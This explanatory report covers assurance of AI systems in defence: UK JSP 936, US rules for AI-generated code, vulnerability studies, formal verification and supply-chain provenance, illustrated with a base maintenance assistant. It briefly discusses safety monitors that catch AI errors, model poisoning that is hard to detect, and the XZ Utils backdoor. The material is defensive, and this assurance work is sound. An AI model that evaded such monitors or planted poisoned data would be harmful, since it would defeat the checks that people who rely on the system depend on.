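Suppose the contractor claims that fewer than one in 1,000 of the assistant's orders to shut down a sprinkler pump will lead a technician to shut down the wrong pump. It argues that this can happen only if the assistant names the wrong pump, the planner approves the order, and the label check lets the technician proceed. The contractor supports each step separately.

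| Supporting claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant names the wrong pump in fewer than 1% of drafts | Graders found no wrong pump in 299 drafts based on past faults | The supplier may change the model |
| Planners miss fewer than one bad draft in ten | A tester planted 29 bad drafts and planners caught them all | Planners may read less carefully on a busy day |
| The maintenance application blocks the job if the technician scans the wrong pump | A tester tried every wrong label on the base and the application blocked them all | None |

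The label check is the weakest safeguard, although it seems to have the best evidence because the tester could try every label. The application identifies the right pump by looking up the sensor in the base's equipment register. Suppose an installer entered the sensors of two identical pumps the wrong way round. When the first pump starts to shake, the register lists its sensor under the second. The assistant drafts an order for the second pump, the planner sees a record that agrees with it, and the technician scans a matching label. The technician then turns off a healthy pump while the faulty one keeps running. The 299 test drafts wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the graders looked up the right answers in the same register.

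One wrong entry can therefore defeat all three safeguards, so the base can't just multiply their failure rates together. An engineer can easily check the register by running each pump in turn and seeing which sensor responds. The contractor can then add the result to the case as evidence that the register is right.

A checklist would probably have had an item for whether the base had a label check, and the contractor could truthfully have ticked yes. The test score would have been 299 out of 299. Neither would have given anybody a reason to examine the register. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. One reason, which the pumps illustrate, is that a test result supports a conclusion only if certain other things are true, and somebody has to work out what they are.

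American researchers are interested in the method too. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written at the Department of Defense, organises a project's evidence, from the origin of its training data to its cybersecurity test reports, around explicit "assurance claims". It also requires a plan for maintaining assurance once the system is in use. The paper argues that clear and consistent requirements should speed up adoption, which is plausible given how much time newcomers lose finding out what an authorising official wants.

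### Arguing to a chosen conclusion

The contractor knows what the case has to conclude before writing it. It wants the base to accept the assistant, so it has a reason to choose a favourable sample of faults or leave the doubts column empty. The finished case could do more harm than a test score alone, because it appears to cover everything.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger.

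The usual reply is independent challenge, in which someone who gains nothing from approval tries to refute the argument. The contractor has to answer each doubt with new evidence or a change to the system. If it can't, whoever owns the risk must accept it openly. A good challenger would start by asking how a technician could end up at the wrong pump, rather than by reading the contractor's table, and would probably reach the register quite soon.

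Reviewers may still disagree about whether a case is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports discussions with people who would have to use such cases to certify machinery. Participants found it hard to define objective criteria for accepting a case, though ideally every auditor would reach the same result. Auditors also need to know safety engineering and data science, and a supplier may want to hide its part of the argument to protect its intellectual property.

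These problems limit what a challenger's approval can prove, but the challenge is still useful. If two reviewers disagree about whether busy planners will catch bad drafts, the base has learned what to test next. It would also help if the challenger and the contractor agreed on the claim, the sample and the tolerable failure rate before any results came in, so that the contractor couldn't choose them to fit the results.

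### What JSP 936 requires

Britain's main rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936. Part 1, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is a directive that applies from a system's conception to its disposal. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. A system's safety case has to cover the risks that AI creates, and confidence in the system has to match how much people rely on it, but the directive doesn't require every project to write a full assurance case.

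It rests on five principles:

- *Human-centricity* means assessing a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life.
- *Responsibility* means that identified people answer for what the system does and have a defined way to control it.
- *Understanding* means that the people who deal with the system understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
- *Bias and harm mitigation* means looking for unexpected biases and harms and reducing them.
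- *Reliability* means that the system is demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

In the directive, "reliability" includes security and a sensible response to unfamiliar inputs as well as the probability of performing correctly. The requirement for "understanding" allows for individual outputs that nobody can explain, and relies on testing to show the overall level of risk.

The ministry publishes no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems because it considers compliance to depend on how a system does something, not on what it does. Its requirements apply widely, including to language models in personnel applications and AI for logistics planning, so they would cover a British version of the base's assistant. Common office tools are exempt if the material they produce carries little risk.

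### Who has to sign

Each project needs an ethical risk assessment at the outset, and another whenever a change of scope or output alters its risks. The team combines the likelihood and impact of harm into a rating, which determines who must approve the project. The organisation running the project, such as the Royal Air Force, can approve it if the risks are minor or moderate. Major risks need ministry-level approval, for example from the investment committee. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.

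The approval level depends on *residual* risk, the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended. This spares senior people from reviewing projects that are already under control, but it also means that a wrong assumption about a safeguard can keep a project from the people who might have questioned it. Suppose the assistant would be a major risk if nobody read its drafts, but is rated a moderate one because a planner does. The lower rating keeps the decision inside the air force. If planners miss half the bad drafts, the rating is too low, and the project never reaches the more senior people who should review it. A team should therefore have evidence that a safeguard works before using it to lower a rating.

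Outsiders can't see exactly where one rating ends and the next begins, because the guidance on ethical risk assessment is in Part 2 of the publication. The undated AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources* lists Part 2 as unavailable to the general public.

Every large organisation in the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its board must send the second permanent under secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. The person in charge of a medium- or high-risk project must tell the officer about it. When a system passes from its developers to an operational unit, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

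These officers have a different job from the American authorising official, who judges the security of one system. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), they make sure that their organisation has suitable processes, and don't test or certify systems themselves. A yearly statement can therefore be accurate about the air force as a whole without showing a base commander whether a particular assistant works. The project team and its challengers have to establish whether it does.

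If severe harm is occurring or there is a catastrophic risk, the organisation must halt development or use until it can manage the risk. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of service for review.

### From operating conditions to updates

A team has to define the conditions in which its tool works and explain them to the people who own the risk. It must show that the tool performs acceptably across those conditions, including at their edges, and behaves safely outside them. If the base buys a kind of chiller that is new to the assistant, a safe response would be not to draft an order. The team must also limit what the system can do. For example, a limit could stop the assistant from ordering two sprinkler pumps to be switched off at the same time.

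Performance targets have to suit those conditions, and the confidence that the tool meets them has to match the risk of failure. When a tool takes over work that people used to do, the directive allows the team to argue that it is "globally at least equivalent", meaning no worse overall. That is a sensible standard because people make mistakes too, but an overall comparison can hide an increase in dangerous errors. For example, an assistant might cut the number of wrong orders from the planners' 40 a year to 20, but increase the number for fire pumps, where mistakes are dangerous, from two to five.

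Engineers also cannot check a trained model the way they normally check software, by tracing requirements to code. For ordinary software, they break a general requirement, such as drafting an order for the pump that raised the alarm, into detailed ones, such as copying the pump's number from a certain field. A tester can then match each detailed requirement to some code. A model that has learned to write orders contains no such code, so the team must instead show that the training method and the data together meet the intention of the original requirement. The contractor could do this for the fault predictor, but hardly for a rented language model whose training data it has never seen.

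The directive lets teams choose how to develop software but makes some steps compulsory. Teams must analyse the hazards that the AI introduces, including failures in its data. Like American teams, they must keep the data for independent testing separate from the developers' own. After an update, they must test old abilities as well as new ones, because a retrained model can get worse at something it used to do well.

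Once a system is in use, the British directive requires somebody to monitor its performance "at an appropriate rate". *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that a system that tested well can fail six months into service. The directive doesn't specify whether monitoring should be hourly or yearly. That flexibility is reasonable in rules that cover both personnel software and drones, but each project must choose and justify its own rate. The American testing manual for AI has more detailed procedures but excludes generative AI, whereas the British directive covers language models but has no comparable procedure for testing them.

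### What suppliers have to show

Ten months before the directive, CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, examined AI that British national security bodies buy from industry. It warned of opaque supply chains, too little ethical checking and weak testing of AI security, and said that nobody had made a concrete proposal for assuring such systems in national security. It proposed a way for these bodies to evaluate AI that industry had at least partly designed. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, accepted that the government needed outside developers because it lacked the skills and money to build everything itself.

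JSP 936 then required the same confidence in AI bought for the armed forces as in AI that the ministry develops. Teams must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence. A supplier that uses somebody else's software must make a compelling argument that this hasn't undermined confidence in the result. The base's contractor would therefore have to explain why an assistant that uses another company's language model is still dependable. If the evidence falls short, the ministry's team may have to do more assurance work itself. If too much uncertainty remains, the ministry must not adopt the AI.

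The Defence AI Centre, which helps the ministry adopt AI, has since published the *AI Practitioner's Handbook* to show suppliers and project teams how to do this. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary, describes templates for two main documents. A model card records what one model is for, how well it performs and where it is weak. A system card covers the risks and surroundings of the whole system. Even a flawless model card for the fault predictor could leave out the equipment register, which isn't part of the model and belongs on the assistant's system card.

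The handbook also sets out the activities and evidence that a project needs, and the routes for escalating problems among developers, the senior person responsible for the project, the responsible-AI officers and their organisations. Suppliers don't have to appoint a responsible-AI officer, but they will need someone who can deal with the ministry's officers. When Whittaker wrote, the handbook's material on law, ethics and governance was still in development.

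Independent challenge also requires enough people qualified to do it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how to build a market in outside assurance. CETaS and CSEP's *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* finds obstacles to both supply and demand. A supplier that wants independent challenge may therefore struggle to find someone qualified to provide it.

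### Putting the directive into practice

The ministry didn't expect every organisation to comply with the directive at once. A cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools didn't exist yet. The note tells organisations that fall short to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

A year later, 17 organisations had named a responsible-AI officer, and the UK Ministry of Defence described its progress as at a "formative stage". Over half the organisations had introduced training and guidance on AI ethics. Some of the technical experts supporting the officers did so alongside their main jobs, and gaps remained in skills and data management. The ministry also concluded that governance matched the level of AI activity. This conclusion is weaker evidence than the admitted gaps because it is based on the organisations' assessments of themselves.

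In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow carried out a structured review of JSP 936's requirements and identified eight areas of difficulty, according to PulseAugur's summary of the study, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

One difficulty is deciding whether the evidence and argument are adequate. The base could run 299 trials or 2,995, and the directive's instruction to match confidence to risk doesn't determine which. Civilian rules have a similar gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) reviewed 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance in public services and found that they called for testing and oversight but left important choices about measures and thresholds to the organisations concerned.

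Managing the evidence is also difficult, because each test result applies only to a particular version of the model, the integration code and the screen that planners use. When the supplier replaces the model, somebody has to know which parts of the assurance case are no longer supported. The 299 drafts no longer count as evidence, but the check of the equipment register still does.

The eight areas also include human interaction with AI and ethics, which could conflict on the base. Recording how many planted errors each planner catches would make the assistant safer, but it would also put the planners under surveillance, to which they might reasonably object. Teams are expected to balance the directive's principles case by case, so two bases could make different choices and both comply.

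Cockburn and Farrow conclude that JSP 936 provides a foundation for governance, but the ministry needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations to apply it. A review of the requirements can show where they are hard to interpret, but not how often real projects go wrong. Still, the ministry's own report of gaps in skills and data management is consistent with their conclusion.

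Everyday office use of AI is harder to track. Users are responsible for checking the output of low-risk tools outside the directive's scope. For systems within its scope, documents produced with the help of AI must be labelled as such. But Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported in November that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates. Without a central record of AI use, the ministry will struggle to find out how often AI shapes its policies or whether anybody checked the output.

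### NATO and Australia

The ministry says its principles are closely aligned with NATO's. In November 2024 it was supporting the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A shared standard could save work, because a British officer must currently be satisfied that an ally's AI meets British policy before the armed forces use it.

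Australia's rules define AI more exactly than Britain's. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) uses the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which an AI system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Both of the base's models clearly qualify. Britain defines AI as machines doing tasks that normally require human intelligence, which makes it less clear whether a program that only watches for odd vibrations is covered. The Australian settings also have an exception, because the country's signals intelligence agency follows a separate ethical framework.

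### Aircraft are the hard case

People usually have time to notice a bad draft order, but they may not have time to notice a bad command to an aircraft's engine. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, covers AI that could affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features in its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). The notice says the authority cannot yet prescribe how to resolve the differences between AI and ordinary software without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system so that a mistake by the model can't do serious harm.

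The main difference is that trained models lack detailed requirements that engineers can verify one by one, which makes the risk hard to quantify. More testing won't fully make up for this, because nobody can test a complex system in every foreseeable condition. The authority warns that testing is no substitute for sound development.

For early uses, the notice recommends supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets. Developers should then freeze the model and use it only in defined conditions. They can also add safety monitors built by traditional methods. For example, if an AI model proposed a flight path, an ordinary program could reject any path below a safe height. Systems that keep adapting in flight would be much harder to certify.

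The notice is guidance and doesn't ban AI from aircraft. Developers of certified aircraft should agree their approach with the authority early, and the notice refers them to methods such as the University of York's AMLAS, which provides standard patterns of safety argument for machine learning. If no suitable standard exists, they can still use trials and analysis to argue in the aircraft's safety case that the system is safe, and then keep looking for evidence that it is unsafe once it is in service.

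Recognising a dangerous flight path is much easier than planning a good one, so AI can be useful for planning even when an ordinary program can detect its mistakes. The method works less well where no simple rule can identify a mistake. If a model misses a person on a runway and labels the runway clear, a conventional monitor may be unable to detect the error.

The notice isn't aimed specifically at logistics tools, but the authority suggests that its principles may be useful for them. The base's label check is a safety monitor of this kind. It works, provided the register is right, because a computer can compare two pump numbers. The base still depends on the planner to judge whether the assistant was right to blame the bearing, because no such comparison can check that.

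## Requirements for code written with AI

The label check runs without AI, but the contractor may well use a model to write it, which would make it AI-assisted software. Paragraph 3.6 of the Department of War's instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software*, has set specific rules for such software since 8 September 2026.

### What paragraph 3.6 requires

The instruction covers software in acquisition or use, regardless of cost. Software built with research or prototype money is exempt until it enters acquisition or use. A contractor who built the assistant as a research prototype could therefore bring it to the base with no record of which models wrote the code, and would then need one.

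| Subject | What organisations must do | What they still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Hold developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of generated code | How a contractor and the government divide that responsibility |
| Human approval | Have a person review and approve AI changes to security- or safety-critical functions | Which functions are critical |
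| Review and testing | Treat generated code as "unverified input" and give it the same or similar review and testing as hand-written code | Who or what reviews routine code |
| Data | Put non-public code only into approved tools on the department's own systems | Which tools to approve |
| Records | Record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software | Which datasets are significant |
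| Training | Teach developers about common flaws in generated code, secure prompting and licence risks | Which team members need it |

These safeguards are all mandatory for any team that uses AI. Organisations "should" use AI to modernise software and "can" use it to automate development, but neither is required, so a team may still write everything by hand.

An AI coding tool needs formal cybersecurity approval, and designated officials must be able to audit its use. Its supplier must guarantee by contract not to share the department's data and prompts or train outside models on them. The supplier must also have developed the tool under the requirements in DoD's tailoring guide, which is otherwise mostly guidance. A programmer who pastes the assistant's login code into a commercial chatbot breaks these rules, even if the chatbot's answer is correct.

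Human approval is compulsory only for critical changes. All generated code needs an explicit review for vulnerabilities, logical errors, licence problems and several other faults, but paragraph 3.6 doesn't require a person to do it. A team could reasonably leave the assistant's help page to an automated reviewer. But a routine change can break a critical function. For example, a model might tidy up a shared clock routine and mistakenly make it return local time instead of universal time. On a base five hours behind, a login session due to end at 14:15 would then stay open until 19:15. The team wouldn't have called the change critical, because it didn't touch the login module.

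Responsibility is also less settled than the first row of the table suggests. Harper took the rule to mean that staff could be held responsible if things go badly. DoW's *Play* on agentic workflows, written for the department's software teams when the instruction was still a draft, instead holds the person who approves generated work accountable for it. On contractor teams, it says accountability runs through government officials, not the individual contractor developer. Both views can be right if the programmer is responsible for writing the patch and the official for accepting it, but each of them needs to know that beforehand.

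Paragraph 3.6 of the instruction also requires organisations to keep monitoring an AI tool's performance benchmarks while it is in operation. This rule applies to the assistant's two models and arguably to the coding tool. If it does cover the coding tool, the contractor could track how many of the tool's suggestions reviewers reject and how many need repair after release.

### How often generated code has flaws

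Studies agree that AI-written code often has security flaws, but their rates run from about one file in eight to every script tested.

*Broken by Default* (2026) compared seven models on 500 prompts each and found vulnerable code in 55.8% of the answers on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 48.4%, and GPT-4o did worst, at 62.4%. The kind of task mattered more than the choice of model. The rate was 87% for integer arithmetic and 67% for memory allocation, so a different mix of prompts would have produced a different average.

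*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) compares routine automation scripts that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini wrote from identical requests. Every script had exploitable flaws. Nine of the 17 kinds of flaw appeared in code from all three tools, so switching tools would not have removed them. Another AI tool, Claude Code, reviewed the scripts for vulnerabilities, so the findings depend on its accuracy.

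The rate is lower for code that somebody decided to keep. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files that programmers had attributed to AI in public GitHub repositories. Of the Python files, 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness. Some programmers had probably repaired the code before publishing it, and the figure excludes any weaknesses the scanner couldn't recognise.

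It is unclear whether newer models write more secure code. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reviews older studies that found vulnerabilities in about 27% of GitHub Copilot's code and in nearly 30% of Python snippets from three tools. A larger study of nine models writing in C found a rate of 62% or more. These rates can't show a trend because the tasks and languages differ. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites Wessling, who found that 45% of samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better.

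The results in *Broken by Default* are slightly more hopeful. GPT-4.1 produced vulnerable code 54.0% of the time, against 62.4% for the older GPT-4o, and with 500 prompts per model that gap is probably not due to chance. Llama 4 Scout did two points worse than Llama 3.3, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison includes none of the strongest models of late 2026, so it is poor evidence about a tool the contractor would use now. The contractor could learn more by giving its approved tool a few hundred past tasks from its own codebase and having someone count the flaws in the code it writes.

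This evidence shows that the department is right to call generated code unverified. Concluding that AI writes worse code than people do would also require testing both on the same tasks.

### Whether people can review it all

The instruction relies on human reviewers where mistakes would do the most harm, but there is little evidence that they catch those mistakes. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites Ji and colleagues, describing developers who trust generated code too much, skip critical review, and rate the code as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. DoW warns that reviewers under time pressure may approve code without really evaluating it, and that experience reviewing human-written code may not carry over to code written by a model. This evidence does not show what share of flaws reviewers miss.

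The amount of code makes the problem worse. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes how AI tools have progressed from writing short snippets to producing nearly complete applications. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, reports that the share of GitHub projects using such agents has more than doubled since late 2025. That figure measures how widely people use agents, not how much code they accept, but the number of reviewers is unlikely to have doubled too.

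Suppose a contractor has one good reviewer, who can concentrate on code for four hours a day. If the programmers submit 1,000 lines a day, the reviewer has about 14 seconds for each line. If they start using AI and submit 5,000, the reviewer has about three. The contractor can hire four more reviewers, release less code or accept shallower reviews. Shallower reviews are the easiest option because nobody has to decide on them.

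DoW advises teams to monitor the ratio of review to output, and calls a human reviewer who can't keep up "compliance theater, not assurance". Carroll makes the same criticism of authorisation paperwork. The guidance is more realistic on this point than the instruction, which sets no limit on how much one person may approve.

Human review is still worthwhile for the few hundred lines that control logins or pumps, particularly because a reviewer may know things that aren't in the code, such as that the night shift shares one terminal. A model wouldn't account for this unless someone included it in the input. But if a person has to approve 5,000 lines a day, the approval mostly determines who is held responsible for errors.

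### Tests and scanners

Software can check every line of every version, which leaves people more time for the critical parts. The easiest check is a test, which runs the code on an example and compares the result with the right answer. Tests catch many errors, but if a model gets a request wrong, the same error can appear in both the code and its tests. Paragraph 3.6 sensibly counts generated tests as generated code, so they need review too. A person could list the situations to test and leave the model to write the test code. The team could also break the program on purpose and see whether any test fails.

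*Static analysis* examines code without running it and looks for known kinds of mistake, such as a database command that includes whatever a user typed. *Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Both are good at finding faults that look the same in every program.

Automated tools are much worse at finding logic bugs, in which a program breaks the rules for how it is supposed to work. If a program shows a visiting contractor every building's repair records, nothing crashes and no line of code looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. A team can therefore add a model as another reviewer without building anything elaborate,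 though the model still has to be given the rules or guess them.

### What a proof guarantees

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas a test covers only one. The proof requires a *specification*, which is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, and a mathematical description of the computer that will run it. An AI model then searches for a proof that the program meets the specification on that computer, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step.

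Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that formal proof suits language models unusually well, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The argument is good, and later developments have favored it.

The largest example is a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, announced on 22 October in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude, Anthropic's model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components from which programmers build applications. The researchers turned what each existing fuzz test checks into a specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of 239 test programs,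 the proof shows that any input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check built in by the programmers). This is far more than fuzzing can show, since no fuzzer could try every input of that size.

The guarantee has limits, and each matters to somebody who wants to rely on it:

- It doesn't show that the output is right. A library could unpack a file into the wrong text and still exit normally.
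- It covers the ways in which the test programs call a library. An application may call it differently.
- It assumes a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory.
- It covers the code that Claude checked. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, older copies of the library still have the bug.

The earlier proofs are for RISC-V processors, which leaves a large gap for the base because its maintenance server probably has an x86 chip. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips. People also usually load the libraries from separate files when a program starts, which the proofs don't cover. Leip's team has since proved a security property of a complete x86 program, though it too is single-threaded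 and has its libraries built in. The x86 work was harder. For example, a routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version. The x86 proof also assumes that the program runs on one specific processor and that nothing outside interferes with it.

Still, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that in the project, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, speaks of a billion. In either case, nobody has to read the proofs, because the proof checker verifies them.

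People do have to read the specification, because a login program that lets everybody in can still be proven never to crash. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its own specification and its own model of the system, and that choosing these has become the bottleneck now that AI writes the proofs. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point holds regardless. Keles, who is optimistic about the method, also complains that people mean very different things by "formally verified".

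Even a careful person can write a prompt that asks for the wrong thing. DoD's *Play* on code generation illustrates what a prompt looks like with a request for a Python function that hashes passwords with SHA-256. But SHA-256 is so fast that a thief with a stolen password file could test billions of guesses a second, which is why good systems use a deliberately slow function. Even if the model's code were proven to compute SHA-256 correctly, the passwords would still be badly protected.

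Specifications can cover much more than whether code crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, without changing that code. One property was authentication, which means that people are communicating with whom they think they are. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description that people have to trust. That is still a lot to read, but it is about 1/250 the length of the proof, and much of the processor description should be reusable for other programs.

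### A patch to the login module

Planners log in to the assistant with their common access cards. The login module verifies that the card is genuine and checks with a department server that it hasn't been cancelled, for instance after being lost. On busy mornings the server doesn't respond, so the module rejects every login and work orders pile up. The contractor's programmer asks a coding tool to fix this.

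The module's code isn't public, so the programmer has to use an approved tool on the department's systems. The programmer also has to decide how much the tool may do. DoW's scale for this runs from level 0, where AI only gives advice, to level 5, where it releases code without waiting for approval. The guidance doesn't recommend level 5 for most environments, and teams working above impact level 2 should start at level 0 or 1. The assistant is at impact level 5, so the tool drafts the patch and the programmer copies it in by hand.

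The tool suggests eight tidy lines that make the module accept the card if the server doesn't answer within three seconds. It also writes a test in which the server doesn't respond and a planner gets in. The patch solves the problem the programmer described and passes the test. The scanner finds no known flaws in the patch, which could also be proved not to crash.

Logins are security-critical, so a person has to approve the change. DoD recommends treating generated code like a junior developer's work and says to "always review, never assume". The reviewer should check what happens if a card is stolen, as well as whether the eight lines do what the programmer asked. Anyone who had the card and its PIN could block the connection to the server, wait three seconds and log in.

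The reviewer rejects the patch and writes down what the module should do:

| Server's answer | Stored list of cancelled cards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Card is valid | Not needed | Accept |
| Card is cancelled | Not needed | Refuse |
| None | Under 24 hours old, card not on it | Accept |
| None | Under 24 hours old, card on it | Refuse |
| None | 24 hours old or more | Refuse |

The first patch gets the last two rows wrong. The tool writes a second patch, which downloads a signed list every hour and uses it when the server doesn't respond. The reviewer writes a test for each of the five rows, and this time reads the code with those cases in mind.

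The contractor could also prove that no session opens unless the server or a recent list has cleared the card. A proof would cover timing cases that five tests might miss, such as an answer that arrives just as the three seconds run out. The tests and a careful reviewer are probably enough for one module on one base, but a proof would be well worth the effort if the department used the same login module in hundreds of systems.

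Neither method can show whether 24 hours is the right limit. If the server doesn't respond, somebody could use a stolen card until the module next receives an updated list, which could take most of a day if the module can't download one. The programmer shouldn't accept that risk on the base's behalf, so the programme manager takes it to the authorising official, who might prefer a four-hour limit even though it would lock out a few more planners.

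The rest of the release is routine. The programmer records which model and version wrote the patch, and the reviewer approves it under their own name. The pipeline then runs the old login tests and the five new ones before installing the patch, and keeps the previous version in case the base needs to restore it. The module also logs every login that it accepts from the stored list. If the number of these logins jumps, either the server has failed or somebody is blocking it, and the security staff should find out which.

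## Tracing code, data and models to their source

The latest change to the login module has a clear history, because the programmer recorded which model wrote it and a named reviewer approved it. Most of the assistant's code has no such history. The contractor's joining code uses free libraries that strangers wrote, and those libraries use others. If one of these libraries turns out to be dangerous, the base has to find out whether the assistant contains it, where the copy came from and whether anybody has tampered with it.

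A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The assistant's SBOM might show that the joining code includes libexpat, the XML library in which Claude found a buffer overflow, and which version. The base could then check in minutes whether it needs the repaired version. The SBOM wouldn't show whether the joining code ever runs the faulty part of libexpat, or whether the contractor made its own mistakes, such as reading Fahrenheit as Celsius.

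Provenance is a verifiable record of where software, data or a model came from and how it was built. It could show that the contractor downloaded libexpat from the project's own site rather than from a stranger's copy. An accompanying signed build record links a finished file to the source code and tools that produced it. Like the predictor's signed hash, this record reveals whether a file was swapped on its way to the base, but not whether the source code was altered before the build.

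These records are of little use without vulnerability disclosure, in which a supplier or researcher tells users about a flaw. Disclosure can cover only flaws that somebody has found and decided to report. The records also would not show that an installer had swapped two pumps' sensors in the equipment register, because the register is the base's own data.

### What paragraph 3.5 requires

Paragraph 3.5 of the Department of War's instruction 8430.01 requires all software on the department's networks to have machine-readable evidence of its components, build integrity and security. The requirement covers firmware, operating systems, applications and cloud services, so it applies to both the joining code and the service that hosts the rented language model. The department's CIO decides which formats are acceptable.

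Organisations must keep an accurate software bill of materials (SBOM) for each piece of software, including the libraries that its libraries use. The SBOM should be complete or state where it isn't, so that staff on the base know which components the supplier couldn't see inside.

The build must be automated, observable and protected from tampering, and it must generate the provenance and a signed chain of custody. Teams must also test the software against a common set of security requirements, which range from logins and encryption to recovery after a failure.

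The evidence then goes to the people who judge the system's risk. This evidence is compulsory, but an accurate SBOM can still list libraries with known flaws, and the authorising official has to decide whether those flaws matter.

Once the software is running, organisations must monitor it continuously for vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks. To stay on the network, suppliers must report critical or actively exploited flaws by a deadline the CIO sets. This requirement gives the department some power over a large commercial supplier, but only for flaws that the supplier knows about and admits.

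Before using anybody else's component, a team has to address six risk factors. Suppose the joining code needs a free library that decodes sensor messages:

- *Sustainment*: whether people still maintain the library and answer questions about it.
- *Source trustworthiness*: whether the contractor got it from a reliable place.
- *Dependencies*: which other components it brings with it, and their flaws and licences.
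- *Security posture*: how its developers handle vulnerabilities, and how fast they fix them.
- *Integrity protections*: whether releases carry signatures, and whether anyone can rebuild the library and get an identical file.
- *Foreign influence*: whether an adversary could own, fund, contribute to or control the project.

The instruction doesn't specify which answers should rule a component out. That flexibility is necessary when assessing foreign influence. Huawei's engineers have contributed a lot of code to Linux, so banning every component with a Chinese contributor would remove the operating system from most of the department's cloud servers.

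Open-source components also need a review of their licences, their community and who controls the project. Control matters because a malicious contributor can gain the right to publish releases, as happened with XZ Utils, a small compression tool included in many versions of Linux. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in it. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years helping the project's overworked maintainer and gained the right to publish releases. Part of the malicious code was in the release files but not in the public source code, so a build record might have exposed the mismatch. An SBOM alone would not have revealed the backdoor, because it would have listed XZ Utils under its correct name and version.

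### Why a model is harder to trace

An SBOM can list the fault predictor as one file with a name, a version and a hash. That entry would be accurate, but the base would learn very little from it about what the predictor does.

With ordinary code, a reviewer can compare two versions and see which lines changed. When the contractor retrains the predictor, nearly every number in the file may change slightly, and no reviewer can tell from the numbers which changes matter. Rebuilding a model is also much harder than rebuilding ordinary software. Anybody with the source code can compile a library again and compare the result. To do the same for a large language model, they would need the original training data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing. Even then, small differences in how processors round numbers could produce a different file.

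Suppliers often don't disclose their models' training data. Developers of open-weight models usually don't either, even though they publish the trained weights for anyone to download. Full disclosure wouldn't rule out poisoning, since poisoned examples can look harmless when inspected one at a time.

A model can also be derived from another model. In fine-tuning, a developer takes an existing model's weights and trains them further. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did both in January 2025 when it took open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta and trained them on answers from its own R1 model. A model made this way from Meta's weights has both American and Chinese origins, which a component list with a single "country of origin" field can't record.

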